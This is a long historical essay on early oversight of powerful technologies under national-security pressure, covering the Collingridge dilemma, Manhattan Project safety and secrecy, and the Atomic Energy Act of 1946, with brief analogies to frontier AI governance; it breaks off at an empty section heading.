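# How governments first regulated powerful technologies under national-security pressure

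## What a minimal early framework is and how security pressure shapes it

A minimal framework is a first set of oversight rules and bodies for a new technology that a government keeps small on purpose, leaving most questions to officials' discretion or to later law. Since the 1940s, governments have set up such frameworks for nuclear weapons and reactors, encryption, dangerous pathogens and, most recently, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They did so under security pressure, meaning that decision-makers believed delay or disclosure would help a military rival.

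Officials can be wrong about how close a rival is. Many of the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, said they joined to keep Germany from building one first. Few of them left once it was reasonably clear that Germany would not build one. The forum essay *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the bomb arrived perhaps a decade earlier than it would have without scientists who argued for it and volunteered, though nobody can check that. Rules respond to what officials believe about a rival, so a distant rival they think is close causes as much haste as one that really is.

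The belief also doesn't determine how much to regulate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on AI policy, examines what it calls the "regulation sacrifice" mindset, the view that softer governance speeds up innovation and so strengthens security. That view is a further claim that needs its own evidence. An official who fears a rival may just as well want more rules about locks, guards and clearances.

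Much of this history concerns fissile material, such as uranium-235 and plutonium-239. When a neutron strikes an atom of this material, the atom can split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further atoms. With enough material in one place, this becomes a self-sustaining chain reaction. In a bomb the reaction grows uncontrollably within a fraction of a second, while a reactor holds it at a steady rate to produce heat or make plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, so making a bomb requires large, expensive plants, either to concentrate the uranium-235 or to produce plutonium. A state that controls these plants therefore has strong control over the technology.

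AI offers governments a weaker point of control. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at the time of its release, so which models qualify changes from year to year. Training one takes enormous computing power, which a government can try to measure. But the product is a file of numbers, the model's "weights", and anyone who obtains the file can copy it.

### What "minimal" can mean

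A framework can be small in several largely independent ways. A government may create few institutions, perhaps a single commission, or give them a narrow scope. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) proposes limiting oversight of AI weights to the few models that pose credible threats to national security, such as those that took the most computing power to train. Lawmakers often write these limits as threshold rules, which apply only when a measured quantity passes a stated number.

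The rules may also carry an expiry date, after which they lapse unless the legislature renews them. A gentler option is for legislators to state from the start that the law is provisional. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), Congress declared that the social effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined" and that any legislation would need revision from time to time. The act itself had no expiry date, but the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (1976) shows that the first commissioners' terms were to end two years after enactment.

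An early framework may also compel little. Its rules may request rather than order, or the legislature may tell the regulator to hold back. When Congress allowed civilian reactors to be licensed in 1954, it told the AEC to impose only the "minimum amount" of regulation that would let it meet its obligations, an instruction that is still in the U.S. Code. Those obligations include protecting public health and safety, so the instruction is less definite than it looks, because someone must first judge how much regulation safety needs.

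A government can regulate safety lightly while imposing strict secrecy. The statute Congress enacted on 30 August 1954 included a duty to regulate industry as little as possible, but it also set penalties for offences involving Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information that American law treats as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. An offender who intends to injure the United States can be imprisoned for life, and until 1969 could be executed.

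Counting only the safety rules therefore underestimates the state's reach. The 1997 *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* of a US commission on government secrecy describes secrecy as "a form of government regulation", but one whose extent and content the public cannot know. The commission also found that secrecy outside the nuclear field had never had a basis in statute; presidents ran it by executive order.

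### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why early rules go wrong comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and are able to change the technology. In the early years they can change it but do not know what to change. Later they know, but as Collingridge wrote, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

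Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered its design or use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. These effects are now well known but expensive to remove. He called the obstacle entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the car, so changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later law review article, adds a political obstacle. By the time the risks are clear, some groups have an interest in keeping the technology.

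Collingridge still saw some hope of controlling technology, but he gave up on prediction because people who make early decisions cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He relied instead on what he called corrigibility. A corrigible decision is one whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply, and correct at little cost. According to Genus and Stirling, he therefore favoured many small units over a few large ones, low fixed costs, and keeping several technical options open.

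A minimal framework seems to follow this advice in part, since a legislature can replace a small set of rules more easily than a large one. This makes mistakes easier to correct, but it doesn't help expose them unless someone has the job of looking for them.

Croy objects that corrigibility costs money and that early on nobody can say how much to spend on it. If air pollution was unforeseeable in 1908, so was the cost of monitoring it. He adds that when time is short, as in the race to the moon, a less flexible course can be at least as reasonable. This is a reasonable argument for haste under security pressure, but it depends on the urgency being real, because a government whose rival is far behind gains nothing by giving up flexibility.

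*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) identifies assumptions behind the dilemma about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. It notes that Collingridge was not very specific about "early" and "late", and that he pictured control as something outsiders exert on a technology that others make. A secret weapons programme does not fit this picture, because the state both makes the technology and controls it. The state could in principle stop the work with one order, but it may have no reason to, and no one independent enough to give it one.

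The historical record also counts against the strictest form of Collingridge's dilemma. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, regulators have done well when a new technology causes harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, and also when engineers could build precaution into equipment and training. Civil aviation belongs to the second group. Nuclear power is a more contentious member of that group, and Collingridge had regarded it as the strongest example of his dilemma. The article puts projected deaths from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania at zero, but it projects about 4,000 early deaths from Chernobyl.

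Regulators have struggled more with newly identified mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities. That last description fits a general-purpose AI system far better than a reactor. According to the article, letting control lag behind and then catch up works only if no sudden collapse or irreversible damage comes first.

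### What secrecy and rivalry add

Secrecy makes the early ignorance last longer. People learn about a technology's harms from operating it, from accidents and from the criticism of specialists who have no stake in it, and classification excludes most of those specialists. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge gave two reasons, among others, why expert bias goes undetected: bureaucratic rules that impose secrecy or shield key facts from criticism, and the dominance of a field by a handful of experts. His example of dominance was lead, where the findings of the leading authority in the 1930s came to determine an erroneous threshold for safe exposure. A secret programme deliberately creates the same reliance on a few experts by limiting who may know about the work.

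*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work by Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can severely damage both an organisation's own deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs.

Rivalry mainly affects the other half of the dilemma by making it harder to change course. Collingridge listed competition, between states as well as firms, among the obstacles to correction. Competitors come to see one line of development as the future and concentrate on perfecting it, so the alternatives fall behind. Crash programmes also tend to have the features he found most expensive to reverse: large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. Security pressure adds a further obstacle, because any pause to fix problems looks like an advantage for the other side.

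The two effects compound. Lawyers already speak of a "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. When a technology's early years are secret, the public and most of the legislature may not learn of it until factories, careers and military plans already depend on it, so they have no chance to control it while that is still easy.

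Defenders of secrecy can answer that it gives a government time that it might use to improve safety. In the same review of the nuclear analogy, the philosopher Toby Ord doubts this because Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security and he expects rivals to stay about as close behind in AI. But his evidence can also support secrecy, because if spying let the Soviet Union catch up in four years, as *Are you really in a race?* claims, then the information was worth guarding but was guarded badly. Either way, the secrecy kept the public at home uninformed, while the Soviet Union learned much of what was hidden.

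### The tools available at the start

A government that wants to act early has a fairly short list of instruments to choose from.

- Ownership: the state keeps the material or the plants for itself, or lets others hold them only on its terms, as with fissile material under the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951).
- Secrecy: officials forbid disclosure, although with nuclear research, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recounts, physicists began withholding results before the state did.
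- Licensing: nobody may build or operate without permission, which is the rule for American nuclear facilities in ELR's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)*.
- Expert review: specialists examine a design, an experiment or a paper before it goes ahead, as committees did for work on altered DNA in the 1970s.
- Reporting duties: developers must tell the government what they are building and what their tests found, as a 2023 presidential order required of some AI companies.
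- Liability rules: whoever causes harm pays for it, and the law may demand proof in advance that they can, as the Price-Anderson Act does of reactor operators.
- Export limits: goods or knowledge may not leave the country without approval, the main American instrument against the spread of strong encryption.
- Voluntary commitments: developers promise to follow a practice that no law enforces.

These tools address different parts of the dilemma. Reporting and expert review mostly produce knowledge. Ownership, licensing and export limits give a government control, but it can have a great deal of control while learning very little about safety. Liability deters people by making them fear having to pay damages, but this fear is weak when the harm is still unknown or when secrecy keeps victims from finding out who caused it. Voluntary commitments are the quickest to arrange but also the easiest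 to abandon.

### Five questions for every case

The decision-maker may be a general, a commission, a minister or the developers themselves, and it matters whether the same body also has to make the programme succeed.

What is compulsory? A rule may read as an order and carry no penalty, or bind only those who accept government money.

Legislators, courts, independent scientists and people living near a plant are the obvious outsiders who might be given a view into the programme. Oversight is much more limited when only one of these groups has access and is sworn to secrecy than when several have access and can speak about what they see.

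Early rules seldom list what they leave out, so the evidence usually comes from what a later law had to add. It takes some care to distinguish a risk that nobody had thought of from one that officials knew about and set aside.

Sometimes an accident forces a framework to be revised, as with the 1957 fire at Windscale, a British plutonium works. A lawsuit, a rival's success, commercial demand or a date in the statute can also force revision. The cause shows whether the framework included a way to find mistakes or whether revision had to wait for an outside shock.

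### Limits of the sample

The cases are mostly American, with some British material. In both countries legislatures, courts and newspapers could eventually press for change, so the cases are a poor guide to what happens to early rules in states without such institutions. The Soviet Union, France and China also built nuclear weapons under security pressure, and their first rules might well support different conclusions.

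Knowledge of the older cases also depends on what governments have declassified. In 1997 the secrecy commission counted over 1.5 billion pages of American government records that were more than 25 years old and still classified. Historians therefore know most about the episodes that officials chose to release or failed to hide. They would not know about a near-accident that a secret programme successfully covered up, or an internal check that worked quietly. Archives do not yet exist for the AI cases, and the evidence is largely what companies and officials have chosen to publish.

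The last difficulty is that historians study these technologies because they turned out to matter. The sample omits inventions that alarmed a defence ministry and then came to nothing, so it cannot show how often hurried regulation was wasted effort. It also lacks a comparison group of powerful technologies that developed without a military rival in view. Where early rules were thin, the cause may have been security pressure or the technology's novelty, and these cases alone cannot fully separate the two.

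## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946: oversight inside a secret programme

In September 1942 the US Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the Pentagon's construction, in charge of its atomic bomb programme. Congress passed no law about how to run the programme until the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which transferred it to civilians. Groves answered to a handful of officials, most of whom were also responsible for getting a bomb built before the war ended.

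### Who supervised Groves

At a meeting on 23 September 1942, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, named a Military Policy Committee to supervise the project. In a wartime report, the committee described itself as having "general charge of all phases" of developing atomic bombs, and of the plans for using them. Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, was chairman, with the chemist James Conant as his alternate. The other members were an admiral, William Purnell, and two generals, Wilhelm Styer and Groves himself. Bush had been uneasy about Groves, then an unknown colonel, and asked the War Department for assurances about him, according to a history from Y-12, one of the uranium plants built in Tennessee. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a Top Policy Group above the committee kept authority over broad policy.

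The Military Policy Committee's surviving minutes are mostly about speed and method. In December 1942 the committee decided that the plutonium plant needed a new site in an isolated area, which would protect both the public and the project's secrecy. Minutes signed by Groves record that in August 1943 the committee agreed that all work should go ahead "full blast" despite gaps in the science. The committee thus had an early form of dual mandate, in which one body must both promote a technology and regulate its safety.

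Most members of Congress did not know they were funding the bomb. Patterson (1945), a memorandum by the Under Secretary of War, traces the money to Army engineering funds and a budget line for "Expediting Production". Officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret session. Only seven or eight members of Congress knew about one request for $800 million, according to an interview in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Harry Truman, then a senator, asked about the unexplained spending, but Stimson persuaded him to drop the inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Truman did not learn what the money was for until he became president in April 1945. The few legislators who knew could in theory have refused the money, but they knew too little to question how safely the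 Army was spending it.

### What compartmentalisation did

Groves's rule was that people should know only what their own jobs required. This made it hard for any one person to give away the whole design, but it worked less well against a trusted insider. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, gave the Soviet Union detailed knowledge of implosion, the method of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives. Defenders of the rule can reply that Los Alamos applied it most loosely, because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, had insisted that his scientists talk to one another.

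Compartmentalisation also kept safety knowledge from people who needed it. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that a colleague inspected the Oak Ridge plants in Tennessee and found workers handling large amounts of uranium solution. The officers there knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, but nobody had told them that water slows neutrons, so that a much smaller amount in solution can sustain a chain reaction. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain this and told him to warn the Army that Los Alamos could not answer for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew the physics. A visit from another site had exposed the mistake, and compartmentalisation made such visits rare.

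### The doctors and their limits

Robert Stone ran the Health Division of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where physicists built the first reactor. Stafford Warren, a radiologist whom the Army made a colonel, headed the Medical Section for the whole programme. For radiation from outside the body, Stone's division adopted a "tolerance dose" of 0.1 roentgen a day, a limit that American X-ray specialists had recommended in the 1930s. The roentgen measures exposure to X-rays and gamma rays. A worker who received that dose six days a week would accumulate about 30 roentgens a year, roughly six times what American rules now allow.

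Plutonium had no safety standard, because hardly anyone had handled it. The best account of what the project's doctors did is the 1995 final report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton had set up. The doctors began with radium, which had killed dozens of people, including workers who licked their brushes while painting watch dials. Just before the war, an expert committee had set the limit for radium at 0.1 microgram retained in the body. Its chairman said the members would have been comfortable with that level if "our own wife or daughter were the subject".

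The Manhattan Project's doctors derived a provisional limit of 5 micrograms for plutonium by comparing the energy given off by plutonium and radium. Animal experiments then showed that plutonium settles in the part of bone most involved in growth, whereas radium seemed to settle in the mineral part. In May 1945 the Los Alamos chemist Wright Langham supported an operating limit of 1 microgram. He wrote that this would take care of the "medico-legal aspect" and, more importantly, leave only a small chance of poisoning someone if plutonium proved worse than expected.

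Both doctors worked for organisations whose job was to deliver the bomb, and a plant's managers decided whether to stop it. The doctors' clearest power was over individual workers. According to Moss and Eckhardt's *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments*, the plan was to take workers off the job if their internal dose approached or exceeded the limit.

The postwar history of the plutonium limit shows how production could weigh against caution. In 1949 American, British and Canadian experts agreed to reduce the limit to 0.1 microgram, after animal tests suggested that plutonium was up to fifteen times as toxic as radium. Langham objected that this could add millions of dollars to the cost of new buildings at Los Alamos, and also disputed the science. In January 1950 he and four other specialists met in Washington, and Shields Warren, the AEC's head of biology and medicine, approved 0.5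 microgram. ACHRE found that nobody had taken minutes. The 0.5 microgram limit was still in use in 1995, so it may well have been reasonable, but nobody outside a small circle had a chance to challenge it.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942, before Groves took over, Oppenheimer met at Berkeley with theorists including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski (*The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries*, 2023). Teller pointed out that a bomb would create more heat than there had ever been on Earth. If that heat made nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the burning might spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that slavery under the Nazis would be better than running such a risk (Ord, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*,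 2022). Further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that the atmosphere could not ignite.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in Los Alamos report LA-602, dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb had exploded. They compared the rate at which burning air gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy as radiation. Hot electrons give off this radiation, and it escapes because air is transparent. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Where measurements were missing, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, assuming, for instance, that all the energy from fusion stayed where it was released.

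The losses were still greater at every temperature they considered, although the margin fell to a factor of 1.6 near 100 billion degrees. They estimated that heating enough air to that temperature would require the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material. The first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. They conceded that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called further work "highly desirable".

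In a 1959 interview, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the physicists' analysis that would yield such a figure. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too high. If the interview reported Compton accurately, he apparently thought a risk of that size to all of humanity was barely acceptable, a standard that no one outside the programme had agreed to.

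Ord credits the scientists with taking the danger seriously but objects that secrecy ruled out external review, while patriotism gave them a motive to find the test safe. He cites Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test that exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. The comparison is imperfect, because the Bravo designers treated a poorly understood reaction as harmless, while LA-602 treated such reactions as dangerous. Ord's remedy is still sensible, because a second team of cleared physicists could have checked the work independently without breaching secrecy.

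### Fallout from the Trinity test

Los Alamos began to address fallout, the radioactive dust that settles after an explosion, only in the last months before the first test, code-named Trinity. In June 1945 James Nolan, a Los Alamos physician, travelled to Oak Ridge to warn Groves about it. By Nolan's later account, Groves was irritated at first and worried about publicity, but he accepted the need for a safety plan. Monitors with radiation meters would follow the cloud by road, and more than a hundred soldiers would wait with trucks to move people out if readings rose too high. The Army told residents nothing in advance. It prepared a false press statement about an exploding ammunition store, with a line about gas shells to explain any evacuation.

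The bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, the day before Truman was due to open talks with Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam. The project's meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, had recommended other dates, but the test was timed to fit the diplomatic schedule. In one canyon about 20 miles away, monitors measured some 15 roentgens an hour, enough to exceed the workers' daily limit in under half a minute. The next day they found a family living near the canyon in a house that the Army's survey had missed.

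Nobody ordered an evacuation. Five days after the test, Stafford Warren wrote to Groves that the dust had been a potentially very serious hazard over a band almost 90 miles long. He advised that any future site have no inhabitants within 150 miles.

The monitors had mainly measured radiation from outside the body. Many ranching families drank rainwater from their roofs and milk from their own animals, and a review completed for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2010 found that nobody had properly assessed the resulting internal doses. National Cancer Institute researchers tried to do so in 2020. They estimated, with wide uncertainty, that Trinity had probably caused several hundred cancers among New Mexico's residents, mostly of the thyroid. They also estimated that most cancers in the exposed population had other causes. In 2023 a team led by Sébastien Philippe used modern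 weather reconstructions to estimate that the fallout had reached 46 states, Canada and Mexico within ten days. Congress created a compensation scheme for people living downwind of nuclear tests in 1990 but did not include New Mexico's civilians until 2025.

### Two fatal accidents

The Manhattan Project had two deaths from criticality accidents, in which fissile material briefly starts an uncontrolled chain reaction. Both came after Japan had announced its surrender. On 21 August 1945 the Los Alamos physicist Harry Daghlian was working at night with no other scientist present, stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core to reflect neutrons back into it. He dropped a brick onto the core, which set off a burst of radiation, and he died 25 days later. The laboratory then required at least two people and instruments that gave an audible warning for such experiments.

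In May 1946 Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same core, using a screwdriver to hold two halves of a metal shell apart, when the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later, and seven other people in the room received doses of radiation. Los Alamos then stopped doing such experiments by hand and used remote control instead. Between the two deaths, in November 1945, Groves told a Senate committee that doctors had described radiation as "a very pleasant way to die". He was the senators' main source on a subject that few others were free to discuss.

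### The plutonium injections

In August 1944 a vial containing Los Alamos's entire supply of plutonium, ten milligrams, burst in the face of a young chemist, Don Mastick, and he swallowed some of it. The laboratory's doctors could measure plutonium in urine, but they could not calculate how much remained in his body without knowing what fraction of a dose a person excretes each day. The question became urgent in March 1945, when urine tests suggested that some workers had near or above 1 microgram in their bodies.

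Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium: eleven at Rochester, three each in Chicago and California, and one at Oak Ridge. None of the patients stood to benefit. ACHRE found that the results were scientifically useful and that laboratories around the world adopted Langham's formula for using urine samples to estimate the plutonium in a worker's body. The researchers expected no immediate illness but recognised a risk of cancer after ten or twenty years, which they thought they could avoid by choosing patients who would die sooner. But A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado notes that not all the patients were terminally ill, and three were still alive for a follow-up study in 1973.

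Investigators later examined the charts of 16 of the patients and found evidence of consent in only one. That patient received the injection after the AEC began requiring documented consent in April 1947. ACHRE concluded that the Rochester and California patients never knew they were in an experiment that offered them no benefit. Researchers also hid the purpose of the 1973 follow-up from two of the survivors and misled the third.

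### The Interim Committee and the Franck Report

By spring 1945 some insiders wanted wider advice on the bomb's consequences. In March the physicist Leo Szilard prepared a memorandum for Roosevelt, arguing that officials were thinking too much about the present war and too little about the years after it, according to CERN Courier. Roosevelt died before he could meet Szilard.

In May 1945, Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb and on post-war controls. Its members included Bush, Conant, officials from the State Department and the Navy, and James Byrnes, Truman's personal representative. Four leading project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, served as an advisory panel. Nobody represented Congress. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. One member,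 Ralph Bard of the Navy, later dissented and asked that Japan be warned first.

A group of Chicago scientists led by the physicist James Franck sent their own report to Washington on 11 June. Its members included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who had pressed for a plutonium safety programme in 1944. They argued that secrecy could not preserve an American monopoly for long and that a surprise attack would make it harder to win other countries' trust for international control. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. The advisory panel considered a demonstration and replied that it could propose none likely to end the war, but said it had no special competence in political and military questions.

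The Interim Committee changed the preparations for peace by overseeing the drafting of public statements and of the War Department's first bill on atomic energy. It mostly endorsed what the programme's leaders already expected to do with the bomb. The Franck Report did not change the decision to use the bomb, but after the war its ideas helped scientists campaign for civilian and international control. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote much of the report, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which took those arguments to the public.

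### How good was the safety record?

In the programme's defence, more than 120,000 people worked on it at great speed with materials nobody had handled in quantity before. Its doctors learned from the radium tragedy before plutonium could cause another. They also followed 26 Los Alamos men with some of the highest wartime plutonium exposures. By 1994 seven had died, compared with about 16 expected from national death rates. That is reassuring, but the group was small, workers tend to be healthier than the general population, and one of the seven died of a rare bone cancer of the kind plutonium can cause.

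For many others, the evidence is too poor for any verdict. According to AIHA (2025), a National Academies committee concluded that a health study of the project's military veterans was not feasible because the records were incomplete. When the Department of Energy looked for evidence of human radiation experiments in the 1990s, it faced 3.2 million cubic feet of surviving records, many badly catalogued.

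The wartime defence is strongest for plant workers, whom the doctors monitored and tried to protect. It is much weaker for the hospital patients and the families near Trinity, who did not know they were at risk and so could not refuse the risk or seek treatment. Military need might explain the silence in July 1945, but not why it continued. ACHRE found that the AEC's 1947 decision to keep the injections secret was evidently not directly related to national security. An official memorandum from April 1947 warned that publicity "might have an adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

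## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946: civilian control, state ownership and secrecy

By the time Japan surrendered, the War Department had made good progress on a bill that would keep its wartime arrangements in peacetime. Two of its lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, worked on the draft with the Interim Committee. On 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass the bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, nobody had sent it to the Bureau of the Budget or to other departments for review.

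### How the Army's bill lost

The May-Johnson bill would have created a part-time commission and had a full-time administrator and deputy run its daily business. In some circumstances the president could have given both posts to military officers. May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, allowed one day of public hearings, on 9 October, and heard mainly from people close to the War Department, including Groves and Bush.

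Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected to the haste and to the bill's contents. They argued in a petition that the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism" because its own security rules could hide whatever a critic might want to attack. They also objected to the penalties for security violations, which Atomic Archive gives as ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine (the museum gives five years). But Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi, who were among the project's leading scientists, found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings.

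The objectors set up a federation in Washington with a small office and one secretary, and won over groups as different as the League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations. In November, 515 scientists who had done war research at Harvard and MIT called for international control and warned of an arms race, as The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard, M.I.T. Scientists Stress Dangers of Secrecy* (1945) reported. May conceded a second day of hearings. Senator Arthur Vandenberg used a procedural manoeuvre to hold up the bill in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support.

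Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, secured the creation of a special committee on atomic energy and became its chairman. The physicist Edward Condon advised its members, who spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics. On 20 December McMahon introduced a substitute bill. Its first version reflected the scientists' views, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The bill gave full-time civilian commissioners control of atomic energy and custody of the bombs. Groves opposed both measures and thought the bill's security provisions were weak.

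In February 1946, during the hearings, the press reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with papers that implicated, among others, Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime project. The blog post *Liminal 1946* (2013) says that Groves leaked the story himself and was not very worried about the ring. The timing helped his side. McMahon's draft had a section on the "dissemination" of information, which would have left basic science free, but his committee rewrote it as a section on the "control" of information.

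Groves also persuaded Vandenberg to propose a military liaison board, according to the Nuclear Museum. Vandenberg's first version would have let the board review anything it thought relevant to national defence, which could have covered nearly all of the commission's work. After a public outcry, he limited the board's reviews to military applications. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June. The House wanted one military member on the commission itself, but Time reported that the House negotiators backed down. Truman signed the act on 1 August 1946.

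The museum concludes that the scientists succeeded in their broader mission and that Congress relaxed the restrictions on sharing knowledge. The text of the act supports the claim about civilian control but hardly supports the one about secrecy, since the maximum penalty for disclosure was now death rather than the prison term that had alarmed the scientists in October.

### The commission and its overseers

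The act created five commissioners, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent and could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could hold no other job. A general manager ran the organisation under them. The director of Military Application, one of its four divisions, had to be a member of the armed forces but could be a retired officer.

The nine civilians on the General Advisory Committee advised the commission on scientific and technical matters. The Military Liaison Committee represented the armed services. The commission had to keep it informed and consult it about making, using and storing bombs. If the committee objected to a decision, it could appeal to the service secretaries, who could take the dispute to the president.

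The third, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, belonged to Congress. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five of each could come from the same party. Every bill on atomic energy went to it. It could hire experts, compel witnesses to testify and demand documents. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", whereas during the war a handful of legislators had known that the bomb existed and very little else.

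The president kept the most important decisions. Each year he had to set the amount of fissile material to be made. The commission could produce bombs only with his express consent, renewed yearly, and only he could order it to hand weapons to the armed forces.

### State ownership

Congress made the commission the owner of all fissile material in the United States, including any that a private laboratory might lawfully produce later. The commission would compensate the laboratory and might let it keep the material on loan, but the laboratory could never own it. The commission also owned every plant capable of making fissile material, except research facilities that it judged too small to yield enough for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". This exception resembles a threshold rule, but Congress did not set a numerical limit.

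Private companies could still mine and own uranium ore, but once it was out of the ground they needed a licence to transfer or export more than trivial quantities. The act barred new patents on inventions useful solely for weapons or for producing fissile material, and it revoked existing ones with compensation.

When the commission judged that an industrial use of atomic energy had become practical, it had to report to the president on the likely social, political, economic and international effects. The president would send the report to Congress, and the commission could not license the use for another 90 days. This was an unusually direct answer to the problem that Collingridge later described, because officials had to consider the consequences before any companies had an interest in defending the industry. The requirement also relied on a commission whose own purpose was to develop atomic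 energy to describe the drawbacks candidly. Congress replaced the arrangement in 1954, when it opened reactors to private owners.

### How Restricted Data works

Information on certain subjects is Restricted Data automatically, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official judges that releasing a document would do harm and marks it. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives compilation covers "all data" about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power. Information leaves the category only when the commission decides that publishing it would not harm the common defence and security.

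Suppose that in 1947 a chemist at a private university, who had never worked for the government or seen a secret paper, devised a better way to separate uranium-235. Because the method concerned the production of fissile material, the chemist's own notes were Restricted Data as soon as they were written. The act's patent section required the chemist to describe the discovery to the commission within 60 days. To convict the chemist for telling a colleague, the prosecution had to prove at least that the chemist had reason to believe the data would be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign country an advantage. The maximum sentence was then ten years. Intent to help a foreign country raised it to twenty years, and intent to injure the United States raised it to life imprisonment or death, if the jury recommended it.

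The commission could ask a court to forbid any act that was about to violate the statute, including a disclosure. The statute also barred contractors from giving anyone access to Restricted Data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had reported on that person's character, associations and loyalty.

Congress told the commission to permit and encourage enough publication for the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" that science needs. But the officials who had to balance publication against secrecy had a stronger incentive to withhold information. They might be blamed for a foreign bomb if they released too much, whereas the people harmed if they withheld too much would usually never learn of it.

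### The Progressive case

For three decades, nobody tested in court whether the government could stop private citizens from publishing ideas they had put together themselves. The test came in 1979, after *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance. He had read published material, toured weapons plants with official permission, interviewed scientists, and worked out the central idea that radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate package of fusion fuel.

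A copy reached the Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's secrecy powers, and in March the government sued to stop publication. It relied on the definition of Restricted Data and the power to seek an injunction, both of which Congress had kept in the 1954 act. The government conceded that some of the material was already public but argued that nobody had published the combination. The magazine's experts replied that a competent physicist could work out most of it from open sources, including an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller.

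Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because those papers were historical and no statute had authorised an injunction, whereas one did in this case. He also reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage free speech, but wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war that would leave no speech to protect.

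The order lasted about six months. During that time a researcher found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article.

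No appeals court ruled on the merits, so the constitutional question remains open. The case shows that the category can reach people with no connection to the government, at least for a while, but that the law does little to keep an idea secret once several people can reach it independently. The government's best reply is that delay has value even when permanent secrecy is impossible, and that an outline of the principle is far from a working design. That may be so, but by suing, the government also showed readers that Morland had got the principle broadly right.

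### What the act left out

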